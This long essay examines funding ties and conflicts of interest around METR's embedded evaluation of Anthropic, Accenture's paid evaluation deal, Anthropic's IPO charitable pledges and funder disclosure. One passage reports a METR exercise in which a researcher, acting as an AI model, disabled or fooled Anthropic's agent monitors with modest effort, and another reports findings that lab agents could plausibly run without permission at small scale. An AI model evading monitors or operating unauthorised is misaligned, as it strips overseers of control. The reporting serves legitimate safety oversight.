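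The method suits a study of how a community works, but it can't show that the community is wrong. Other fields also train their own members, award their own prizes and depend on a few large funders. Looking at only four kinds of activity, chosen because they are central, probably also makes the community seem more uniform than it is. To show that AI safety is unusually closed, researchers would need to compare it with another young field and check how often people in each changed their views after outsiders objected.

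Policy grants put some of the field's claims to people who have no reason to share its assumptions. Senators also hear from companies that dislike regulation, and Horizon fellows work for hosts from both parties. But outside scrutiny is weaker when a senator's adviser, the think tank that briefs the adviser and the reporter who covers the bill all depend on the same donor. Grants to Horizon, RAND and Tarbell make that situation possible, even if each recipient follows its own rules on independence.

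## The 2026 dispute over who pays the evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier lab should let outside evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. He gave METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. He said Anthropic would adopt the plan immediately, whatever other labs did. He compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

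Critics soon argued that, unlike a bank supervisor, METR was chosen by the labs it evaluated and paid salaries that depended on the value of those labs' shares.

### The accusation

On 14 September Kevin Bass, a Substack author who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), urged Congress to investigate what he called the "Anthropic Network". He argued that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, that they were now worth more than $7 billion and made up most of the foundation's portfolio, and that Good Ventures' money supported METR. He concluded that METR could not risk publishing anything that might hurt Anthropic, and wrote that "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". He added that the same donors funded alarming journalism through the Tarbell Center, and that this journalism increased demand for evaluators.

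The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos had not checked whether Bass was right.

The New York Post focused on personal ties. According to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), which repeats the Post's main points, METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Amodei's former housemate Paul Christiano led. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties to effective altruism at university, and several of her staff came from Oxford, where the movement began. The Blaze concluded that these links created opportunities for bias and even fraud. Having studied at Oxford is very weak evidence of either, but the link to Christiano deserves more attention.

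Bass's argument about money depends on several separate claims, and some of them hold up much better than others.

### Who owns the Moskovitz and Tuna shares

In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle that Forbes did not name. After Bass's post, Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Berger wrote that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving.

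"Our foundation" most naturally means Good Ventures, but the foundation's latest available tax filing can't confirm this. It lists hundreds of public stocks by name but groups private companies into general categories, so Anthropic would not appear by name even if Good Ventures owned the shares. The filing may also predate the transfer. The phrase could instead refer to one of the donor-advised funds or other legal vehicles the couple use, since donors don't always use the word "foundation" precisely.

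Bass is therefore probably right about who owns the shares, and his argument would change little if another of the couple's charities owned them. Moskovitz's reply is fair but incomplete. Although a charity can't hand its profits back to him, giving the shares away did not end his interest in Anthropic's success, because a donor who cares about preventing catastrophes will have more to spend on that if the company does well.

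### What the shares are worth

Bass values the shares at more than $7.7 billion, which matches 0.8 per cent of Anthropic at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. But Forbes gave 0.8 per cent as the most the couple might have donated, so $7.7 billion is an upper limit.

In November 2025 Forbes estimated that the stake was worth $500 million. Anthropic's most recent funding round had valued the company at $183 billion, so the stake would be 0.27 per cent of it, about a third of the share that Bass assumes. New investors in the two rounds of 2026 would have diluted that to 0.23 per cent, worth about $2.3 billion.

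Forbes's two figures are much more consistent if the $500 million was what the shares were worth when the couple gave them away. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in early 2025, so $500 million would have been 0.81 per cent of it. The couple's share would then have fallen to 0.65 per cent after the three later rounds. Bass also dates the $500 million to early 2025.

| Assumption | Share after May 2026 | Value at $965 billion |
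|---|---|---|
| $500 million was the value in November 2025 | 0.23% | $2.3 billion |
| $500 million was the value in early 2025 | 0.65% | $6.3 billion |
| The couple still have Forbes's maximum | 0.8% | $7.7 billion |

The middle row seems most likely. The first two rows are slightly too high because they leave out shares Anthropic has issued to its staff, Amazon and Google. At the $1.33 trillion valuation reported for the company's stock market listing in November 2026, the range would be roughly $3 billion to $11 billion.

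Bass's claim that Anthropic makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio is harder to support. The filing reports $10.1 billion in assets, and a $7.7 billion stake would be 76 per cent of that. But this calculation values the stake at a 2026 share price and compares it with an older total that could not have included the recent gains. If the rest of the portfolio has kept its value, Anthropic makes up 18 to 45 per cent of the portfolio, depending on which estimate of the stake is right and whether the $10.1 billion already included the shares.

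Good Ventures would therefore survive if Anthropic failed, with close to $10 billion left, not counting Moskovitz's personal fortune. Anthropic's failure might come with a wider fall in technology shares, which would hurt the couple more. Even so, Bass exaggerates when he writes that many of METR's funders would "go under" with the company.

### Whether the money reaches METR

METR publishes a list of its supporters and credits its first large-scale funding to the Audacious Project. The list also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Astralis Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. Longview Philanthropy and the German organisation Effektiv Spenden contribute through pooled funds, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund contributes through its recommendations. A small part of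 METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list. The list is incomplete, since METR also thanks "many others", but it would be strange for METR to leave out a funder that paid for most of its work. The list also gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much METR depends on its largest donor.

In 2022, when METR was still a team at the Alignment Research Center, Open Philanthropy gave the centre $1.25 million in general support and a separate grant of $265,000. METR became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. In an August 2026 entry in its *Updates*, METR reported around $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months. The two 2022 grants total about 2 per cent of that amount.

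Protos doubled the $71 million to get an annual figure of $142 million. This is misleading, because donors often commit money for several years at once and METR may not raise as much in the next six months. METR has told the press it has about 35 employees. If each cost $500,000 a year, $71 million would pay for about four years. METR could then lose any one donor without an immediate crisis, which would make it harder for a donor to pressure it.

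METR also refuses money from AI companies and donations that frontier lab employees make or direct. This rule seems to have become stricter. In an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes described limits that excluded senior decision-makers and kept some category of donations below half of METR's funding, which suggests METR would once have accepted gifts from more junior lab staff.

The rule applies to people who work at labs but, as METR describes it, not to outsiders who own shares in them. An Anthropic engineer with $1 million of shares can't give METR anything, while an outside investor with $1 billion of shares can. The engineer is closer to the company, but the investor has far more to lose if METR's findings damage it.

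Tallinn is the clearest example. His stake in Anthropic, worth about $11.1 billion in May 2026, is larger than the highest estimate of the Moskovitz and Tuna stake. His Survival and Flourishing Fund supports both METR and the Tarbell Center. Bass was right that a large Anthropic shareholder funds both METR and journalism about AI, but he focused on the wrong shareholder.

Eric Schmidt was another of Anthropic's first investors, and Schmidt Sciences also supports METR. The pooled funds are harder to trace because an Anthropic shareholder could give to Longview's fund without METR learning the donor's name.

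Coefficient Giving may also still fund some of METR's work through RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR, for Canary, a project in which METR and RAND test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10 million over three years for its work on Canary, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*.

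The critic SE Gyges thinks this money went on to METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), he writes that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funds, and compares the arrangement to a shell game. He suspects everyone involved knew where the money would end up, but admits he can't prove it.

The matching amounts make it plausible that METR received the money, but they don't show that anyone was hiding it. METR was already RAND's partner on Canary, so RAND could reasonably have spent the grant on METR's share of the work. If METR received all $10 million, it would equal 14 per cent of METR's new commitments. That would be a real indirect tie, but far from the "overwhelming" support Bass described.

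### Whether METR has a reason to protect the share price

Suppose Good Ventures did pay METR $10 million a year, and a critical report from METR cut Anthropic's value by 5 per cent. On the highest estimate, the couple's shares would lose $386 million. This would be about 1.3 per cent of their wealth, which is roughly $29 billion if the shares are added to the $21 billion that Forbes India counted. If they cut every grant in proportion, METR would lose about $134,000 a year.

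METR would risk much more by hiding a problem. Its donors pay for accurate information about AI risk, and many would leave if they learned it had suppressed a finding. Some might prefer alarming results, because they fund METR out of concern about AI. The financial incentive Bass describes therefore exists, but it is probably weaker than the incentives to report problems.

A more plausible worry is that METR's staff might hesitate to offend people who could fund or employ them later. Gyges notes that several prominent METR employees previously held senior jobs at Coefficient Giving. Someone who expects to spend their career in AI safety has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with its largest funder. But this gives METR a reason to please Coefficient Giving, not necessarily Anthropic, since Coefficient Giving has funded groups that oppose Anthropic on policy.

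Bass's theory also needs to predict something outsiders could check. In his account, a reassuring report from METR protects Anthropic's shares, and a frightening one also helps Anthropic by feeding the panic that leads to regulation. If every possible finding counts as evidence of corruption, no one can use the findings to judge whether METR is corrupt. A testable version would be that METR treats Anthropic more gently than it treats rival labs, or that it avoids embarrassing Anthropic.

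### What METR has found at Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's safety work, with mixed results. The most favourable is probably the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might deliberately undermine the people using it. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that some places needed more analysis.

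Two months later METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written about AI systems doing AI research in its February risk report, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, the wording and detail of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up greatly before AI could do it entirely by itself.

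In early 2026, a METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher took the place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort". METR added that the monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had seen them. Current AI models would find the same attack very hard because they do much of their reasoning in text that monitors can read.

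These results are unflattering to Anthropic and seem unlikely to raise its share price. They also don't suggest favouritism towards Anthropic over its main rival, OpenAI. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee ran a similar three-week test at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities there too. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without permission on a small scale, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation.

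The most important finding came on 5 November 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic's safety policy had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim and gave METR's researchers 11 weeks of access to internal data.

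METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, whose results are relatively easy to measure. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, in her own view, Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already.

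The finding is awkward for Anthropic on safety, because the company had planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place before it reached that point. It is less obviously bad for the share price, since many potential investors would be pleased that the company is improving its products twice as fast as before. The November report is therefore good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it would publish something that cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot of money. The May review and the test of the monitors are better examples of that.

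### Friends, shared offices and access that Anthropic can withdraw

Gyges puts less weight on money than Bass does. He lists METR's finances after its social ties and its small staff, and his most serious objection is that METR's people are too close to the people they evaluate.

METR has disclosed much of this itself, writing that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges praises this candour but thinks METR understates the problem. He argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that a similar history between the two firms' managers would also matter.

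The best-known history of this kind is Christiano's, but METR has been separate from his Alignment Research Center since 2023, and he doesn't run METR. Current friendships matter more. An evaluator who eats lunch with Anthropic's engineers may learn things no document would reveal, but may also find it painful to write that those engineers have been careless. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

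METR would find it hard to hire people with no friends in the industry, because few people outside the labs and the groups around them know how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities. It could still assign each review to staff without close ties to the company or, as Gyges suggests, pay an accounting firm to publish a review of METR's conflicts of interest.

Gyges also objects that METR is too small, and doubted whether it had enough staff working on evaluations to start a poker game. That was an exaggeration, since METR's website lists about 25 technical staff. But UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team that began work in October had only six people. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff, or nearly 900 for each evaluator.

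His objection about power is harder to answer. A bank supervisor has legal authority, while METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic allows it to. METR's staff know that the company could end the arrangement, and that METR would then lose much of what makes its work valuable. Refusing cash does not reduce this dependence.

The free tokens METR receives from the companies it studies are part of the same problem. Tokens are the units of text that AI models process, and labs charge customers by the token. Gyges points out that METR's free allowance would cost millions of dollars to buy. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and it would be more independent if it paid for the ones it uses in its own research. But it would still need the lab's cooperation for its most important tests, because paying isn't enough to get access to an unreleased model.

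METR used to disclaim the role that Amodei wants to give it. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight, and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. It wanted to develop methods that auditors could use, whether or not it became an auditor itself. Gyges therefore blames both Amodei for making the comparison with banking and METR for not correcting it.

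The November report shows how much a lab can limit what an evaluator publishes without influencing its opinion. METR gave Anthropic a full report of around 100 pages. Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could remove anything from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR could disclose only what access it had received, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a conclusion depended on them.

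Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions and that he shared many of them. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to speed up too.

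His second reason is serious, because METR itself concluded that faster progress is dangerous. But METR could not publish the evidence that might have persuaded a sceptic, so the public had to trust its judgment. Doubts about its independence are therefore more damaging than they would be if anyone could check its work.

Anthropic's newer arrangement with METR, which McCandlish described as separate from the November review, gives the evaluators more protection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team of six METR researchers had started to receive employee-like access. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's publications and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information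 and details of how it designs its models. METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

This partly answers Gyges, who had worried a month earlier about an evaluator with little to protect it from the company. He had conceded that METR would have publication rights but argued that these were not enough. The rights still don't let METR delay a model, fine the company or stay after Anthropic asks it to leave. Their value will depend on whether METR's next report contains the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed in November.

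### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

Bass's payroll remark was wrong about METR, but within four days it described another evaluator fairly well. On 18 September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic to attack its newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

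Spread evenly over five years, $1 billion would be $200 million a year, nearly three times the $71 million that METR raised in six months. Some of the investment may go to things other than Accenture's evaluation work. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it buys from Anthropic while also earning money from it and judging the safety of its products.

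| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from Anthropic | None | Anthropic pays for the evaluations |
| Other benefits from Anthropic | Free tokens | Large commercial relationship |
| Indirect ties | Donors who own Anthropic shares | Not the main concern |
| Social ties | Strong, and disclosed by METR | No well-known ones |
| What it would lose if Anthropic ended the work | Access | Access and income |

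Accenture has some advantages over METR. It can supply far more people, and its staff mostly don't belong to the small AI safety community. It is also a huge company that earns most of its money elsewhere, so losing Anthropic as a client would not threaten it. But the managers who run this project could lose most of their budget, and they will decide how harshly to write. METR's staff also have much more experience testing whether advanced models deceive their evaluators.

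Anthropic has conceded the main objection. In its October announcement, it wrote that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. When it announced the agreement with Accenture, it said that funding from governments or a pool of contributors would be better than its own, but that neither source existed yet. Stanciuc adds that there were no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

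A pool would weaken the link between a lab and its evaluator, because no single company could cut the evaluator's pay after a bad report. But a pool would not help if each lab could still choose which evaluator to admit. Evaluators already get some government money, on a smaller scale. METR receives some from the UK AI Security Institute, but in September 2026 Anthropic still decided whether to admit METR.

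## Anthropic's share pledges and its stock market listing

Anthropic's founders, about half of its staff and the company itself have promised to give away shares worth roughly $250 billion at the price of its November 2026 listing. Even a small part of that would transform AI safety funding. But most of the money hasn't reached any charity, its value moves with the share price, and some of the promises are much easier to break than others.

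### A record listing and a quick fall

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. According to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised another $26 billion in a private sale. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic stock falls below $83 IPO price days after record debut* (2026), they fell to $82 five days later.

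Press reports give very different values for Anthropic because some include shares the company has promised but not yet issued. At $83 a share, it was worth about $1.5 trillion with those shares (the "fully diluted" value) and about $1.1 trillion without them.

Companies usually impose a lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell their shares. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Under Anthropic's lock-up, certain employees and insiders can sell some shares from the first day and more after the company reports its earnings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Before the listing, in February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, Transformer reported.

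Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than 3.37 million shares, worth over $280 million, to the banks that ran the listing. Dario kept about 239 million, including those in trusts he controls, so he sold about 1.4 per cent of his holding. That is too little to indicate whether he will keep his promise to give most of it away.

### The founders' pledge

In January 2026 the seven co-founders pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, nearly all of which is presumably in Anthropic shares. The pledge is voluntary and they can withdraw it, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* from the Swedish business site Dagens PS. A founder who withdrew would damage their reputation but probably wouldn't break any law.

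The value of the founders' pledge has roughly tripled since early 2026. Forbes estimated at that time that each of the seven founders owned 1.8 per cent of Anthropic, or 12.6 per cent in total. At the February valuation of $380 billion, 80 per cent of their combined stake was worth about $38 billion. In November the Associated Press put the pledge at $112 billion, using the $83 price. If that is 80 per cent of the founders' shares, their whole stake is worth $140 billion, or 9.3 per cent of a $1.5 trillion company.

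The prospectus confirms the newer figure. Financial Express lists each founder's holding at the end of September, and the seven holdings total 1.70 billion shares, worth $141 billion at $83 a share. That is 9.4 per cent of the fully diluted total but about 13 per cent of existing shares. Forbes may have used the narrower count, which would explain why its percentage was higher. New shares sold since February also diluted the founders.

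### The employee match

Anthropic employees can pledge shares to charity, and the company matches their pledges. It gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. About half of the staff take part.

This is probably the firmest of the three commitments. One employee has described his pledge as legally binding, and Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its obligations for pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated that the employees' pledges were worth about $23 billion and the company's match $53 billion, or $2.30 for every $1 pledged. If every pledge was matched at one of the two rates, staff on the higher rate made about two-thirds of the pledges by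 value. Early employees will therefore have much more influence than recent ones over where this money goes.

Employees who have pledged shares could still fail to donate them. Once they have given the shares to a charity or a donor-advised fund, they can't take them back.

### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October Anthropic announced that it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It suggested "large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct distributions to specific populations" (quoted in Business Standard, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026). It gave the effects of AI on workers as an example of what the money might address.

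The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. According to Mowshowitz's (thezvi) reading of the prospectus, its shares carry no votes until the fund sells them, so it doesn't give the founders any extra votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Anthropic won't use the shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. That rule covers only the fund. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to the advocacy group Public First Action in 2026, and its founders and staff can still support political campaigns.

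When Anthropic moves shares into a subsidiary, it does not give them away, because it still decides who benefits and when, like a person who keeps savings for charity in a separate bank account. Anthropic controls its fund, whereas the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, as Olson (2026) points out in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

When Anthropic announced the fund, it still needed stockholders' approval and had not decided how the fund would be governed. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the plan but found it "hard to talk about any of this because it's all so abstract". The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of "playing games", according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

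### What makes up the "roughly 20 per cent"

Anthropic says the three commitments together dedicate roughly 20 per cent of its shares to the public good. The table gives an estimated breakdown, based on about 17 billion shares before the listing, because the fund's 850 million shares were 5 per cent of the total. The figure for employees' own pledges comes from dividing TechCrunch's $23 billion by the $95 share price it used.

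| Commitment | Shares | Part of the company | Value at $83 | Value at half that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80 per cent | 1,360 million | 8.0% | $113 billion | $56 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | 5.0% | $71 billion | $35 billion |
| Company's match | 550 million | 3.2% | $46 billion | $23 billion |
| Employees' own pledges | 240 million | 1.4% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
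| Total | 3,000 million | 17.7% | About $250 billion | About $125 billion |

The total is a little below 20 per cent. Anthropic may have rounded up, or it may expect more pledges from staff. The true figure could be lower than 17.7 per cent if the founders took part in the match, because some of their shares would then be counted in two rows.

TechCrunch's widely repeated estimate of $156 billion covers the last three commitments at $95 a share. It leaves out the founders' pledges, which are the largest part of Anthropic's giving.

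People and the company have pledged shares rather than dollars, so halving the share price would halve the dollar value of every pledge. The fund could gain disproportionately from a rise, because Anthropic's board may, but need not, add another 2 per cent of the company's shares for each 50 per cent increase in value. UA.News puts the next threshold at $124.50 a share. If the board added the shares at that price, the fund would own 7 per cent of the company, worth about $148 billion, which is more than double its value at the listing, after a 50 per cent rise in the share price.

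### How quickly the money could reach charities

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan notes that this is a modelled projection for giving to all causes, and that it depends on OpenAI listing as well as Anthropic. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated a similar amount, at least $37 billion a year, from the valuations of leading American AI firms.

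Anthropic's pledges alone would probably produce less than that. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the progressive Institute for Policy Studies, found that the median American foundation with over $1 billion paid out 5.1 per cent of its endowment in 2024, just above the legal minimum of 5 per cent. If the founders' shares and the Public Benefit Fund paid out at that rate, they would distribute about $9 billion a year at the $83 price.

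Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout. Collins and colleagues found that four of the largest organisations offering them held $6.84 for every $1 they granted. At that rate, the staff pledges and the match would pay out almost $10 billion a year. The total for Anthropic would be about $19 billion, so reaching Berger's $40 billion would require a large contribution from OpenAI and other companies, faster spending, or higher share prices.

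Donors could plausibly spend faster. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund provider Daffy, says AI workers are already giving because they see what the technology is doing. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years has little reason to build a foundation to last a century. But the historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have ever "managed to empty the safe", and Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy warned that spending philanthropic money well is hard.

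As the lock-up ends, many employees will become free to sell at about the same time, and charities often sell donated shares soon after receiving them. If employees and charities all sell in 2027, they could push down the price of the shares that employees have yet to give. PitchBook forecasts that 2027 will be the weakest year for Anthropic's shares, with locked-up shares coming onto the market in stages.

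Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens at SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that this delay makes a dollar given now worth more. By his reasoning, smaller donors should give before the Anthropic money arrives rather than assume they are no longer needed.

### How much might go to AI safety

Nobody knows how the donors will divide the money. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of it would go to AI safety research and organisations associated with effective altruism. That fits the history of Anthropic's early staff, who also have the 3:1 match.

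So many people are taking part in the match that the donations will probably go to a wider range of causes. Half of Anthropic's 5,300 staff would be about 2,650 people, over 40 times the number known to have taken the Giving What We Can pledge. Most participants therefore have no documented tie to effective altruism, and a generous match appeals to anyone who already wanted to give to a school or a hospital.

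The founders' known interests are also broad. Jared Kaplan recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students sharing a car, they discussed which charities did the most good. Daniela Amodei told the Associated Press in May 2026 that she expected Anthropic's success to bring more support for disease research and for sharing the prosperity AI creates. The US treasury secretary has said that one co-founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. The founders could still make large gifts for AI safety, but these interests give no reason to expect most of the money to go there.

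The Public Benefit Fund may give even less to safety research. Anthropic says it will continue much of its safety research inside the company, and it set up the fund to make other kinds of giving possible. The ban on lobbying and political giving also rules out funding for some of what policy groups do.

Still, if Anthropic's pledges paid out $19 billion a year, AI safety would need only 3 per cent of that to match the $554 million it received from Coefficient Giving and seven other private funders in 2025. If the share price were half as high, it would need 6 per cent. Safety groups might struggle to hire enough good people to spend the money well.

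Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving "might grow a lot", partly because it wants to spend faster in response to these trends, but that he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Both could easily be true. If Coefficient Giving directed a tenth of $40 billion, it would give about four times what it gave in 2025, and other advisers and donors would direct the rest.

Its share of the AI safety money could be much larger than that. New donors with full-time jobs will want advice, and few organisations offer it on AI safety. Transformer names Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as others that are well placed to help.

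### Living on the wealth of a lab

If safety groups accept this money, many will depend on shares in a company they are supposed to judge. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities whose aims suited their interests. Donors could do this by preferring groups that work with the labs over groups that want to stop them, without asking any group to change its findings.

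Transformer thinks PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI are unlikely to receive much of the money. People with similar views protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Jacob Coxon, who had quit as an Anthropic researcher in September, joined them to call for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. If most of the field's money came from people who had chosen to work at a frontier lab, opponents of such labs would be short of funds however good their arguments were, even if the employees who declined to fund them honestly disagreed with them.

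There are at least many new donors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expects midsize donors to be especially important. A group with 50 such donors can offend one of them without much risk. It is less protected against a fall in Anthropic's share price, which would affect all 50 at once. It is also less protected if the donors share an employer, friends and advisers, because a report that offends one of them may offend many.

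Gifts are also final. Kaufman argues that even if the whole AI industry failed, charities wouldn't face clawbacks like those after FTX's collapse, because Anthropic's employees had earned their shares legitimately. A charity that sells donated shares immediately no longer has a stake in Anthropic, so it risks only the next gift by publishing a critical report. Large gifts that cover several years are therefore much safer for its independence than small annual ones.

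Some groups can refuse the money, as METR does with donations from frontier lab employees, but METR is a well-known evaluator with other donors. A small research group may not be able to, especially if existing funders move to other causes because they expect Anthropic's staff to pay for safety. Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and governments could do a lot to protect the independence of the few groups that judge the labs directly by continuing to fund them, while Anthropic's donors pay for training, biosecurity and technical research that any lab can use.

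### Should the public help pay?

Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, objects to the tax breaks for such giving. In *"Charitable Giving" Isn't What You Think*, he calls charitable giving by the very rich "a giant tax loophole" that lets them replace the public's priorities with their own. He cites an Institute for Policy Studies estimate that up to 74 cents of each donated dollar would otherwise have gone to taxes. Collins and colleagues now put the maximum at 73 cents for the very wealthy.

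Reich estimates that an early employee who sold $10 million of shares that cost almost nothing could owe more than $3.5 million in tax, leaving about $6.5 million. Donating the shares avoids that tax and lets the employee deduct their value from other income. A deduction that saved 35 per cent would be worth another $3.5 million. The employee would then have directed $10 million to charity and be $3 million worse off than after a sale, while the government would have lost $7 million.

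"Loophole" is a little misleading, because the donor still ends up with less money than if they had sold the shares. The calculation also suits a high-earning employee better than a founder. US law limits each year's deduction to a percentage of the donor's income, so someone who gives away $16 billion of shares can use only a small part of the deduction. A founder could also avoid capital gains tax by keeping the shares until death, because heirs owe no tax on gains from before they inherit. Taxes are therefore a poor explanation for the founders' pledge, though they affect how much it costs the public.

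Reich's stronger argument is that if taxpayers cover much of the cost of a gift, they have some claim to a say in how it is used. This applies to gifts for bed nets too, but it is more pressing for AI policy, because the donors became rich from the industry their grantees want to regulate. Reich would allow deductions only for gifts to organisations that serve the poor. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, would qualify, but most AI safety groups would not, even though a catastrophe would harm poor people as well. The founders could still fund those groups with taxed money.

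Moving shares to the Public Benefit Fund, Anthropic's own subsidiary, is not a charitable gift, so the company normally gets no deduction until the money goes to a charity. The fund is also not bound by the rules that come with a foundation's tax advantages, which include paying out about 5 per cent of assets each year and publishing a list of grants. It can keep its shares indefinitely, and the public will learn where its money goes mainly from what Anthropic chooses to publish. The company has said it will issue a public-benefit report on its progress.

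## How funding ties are disclosed

Outsiders learn who pays for AI safety work mainly from US tax filings and from pages that funders and grantees choose to publish. Disclosure requirements for the filings depend on the legal vehicle. Good Ventures must name every group it funds, but when Moskovitz and Tuna give through a donor-advised fund, nobody has to publish their names. Voluntary pages can fill such gaps, though their publishers decide what to include and can later change their minds, as Open Philanthropy did in 2017.

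### What the tax filings show

A private foundation such as Good Ventures files Form 990-PF every year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* require it to list the grants it paid that year, with the recipient, the sum and a purpose more specific than "charitable" or "scientific". It must also list grants it has approved but not yet paid, list its shares and describe its other investments. Anyone can read the return free on the IRS website, so a foundation would achieve little by refusing to show it. The penalty for refusing is $25 a day, up to $13,000, which is trivial for a foundation with $10 billion.

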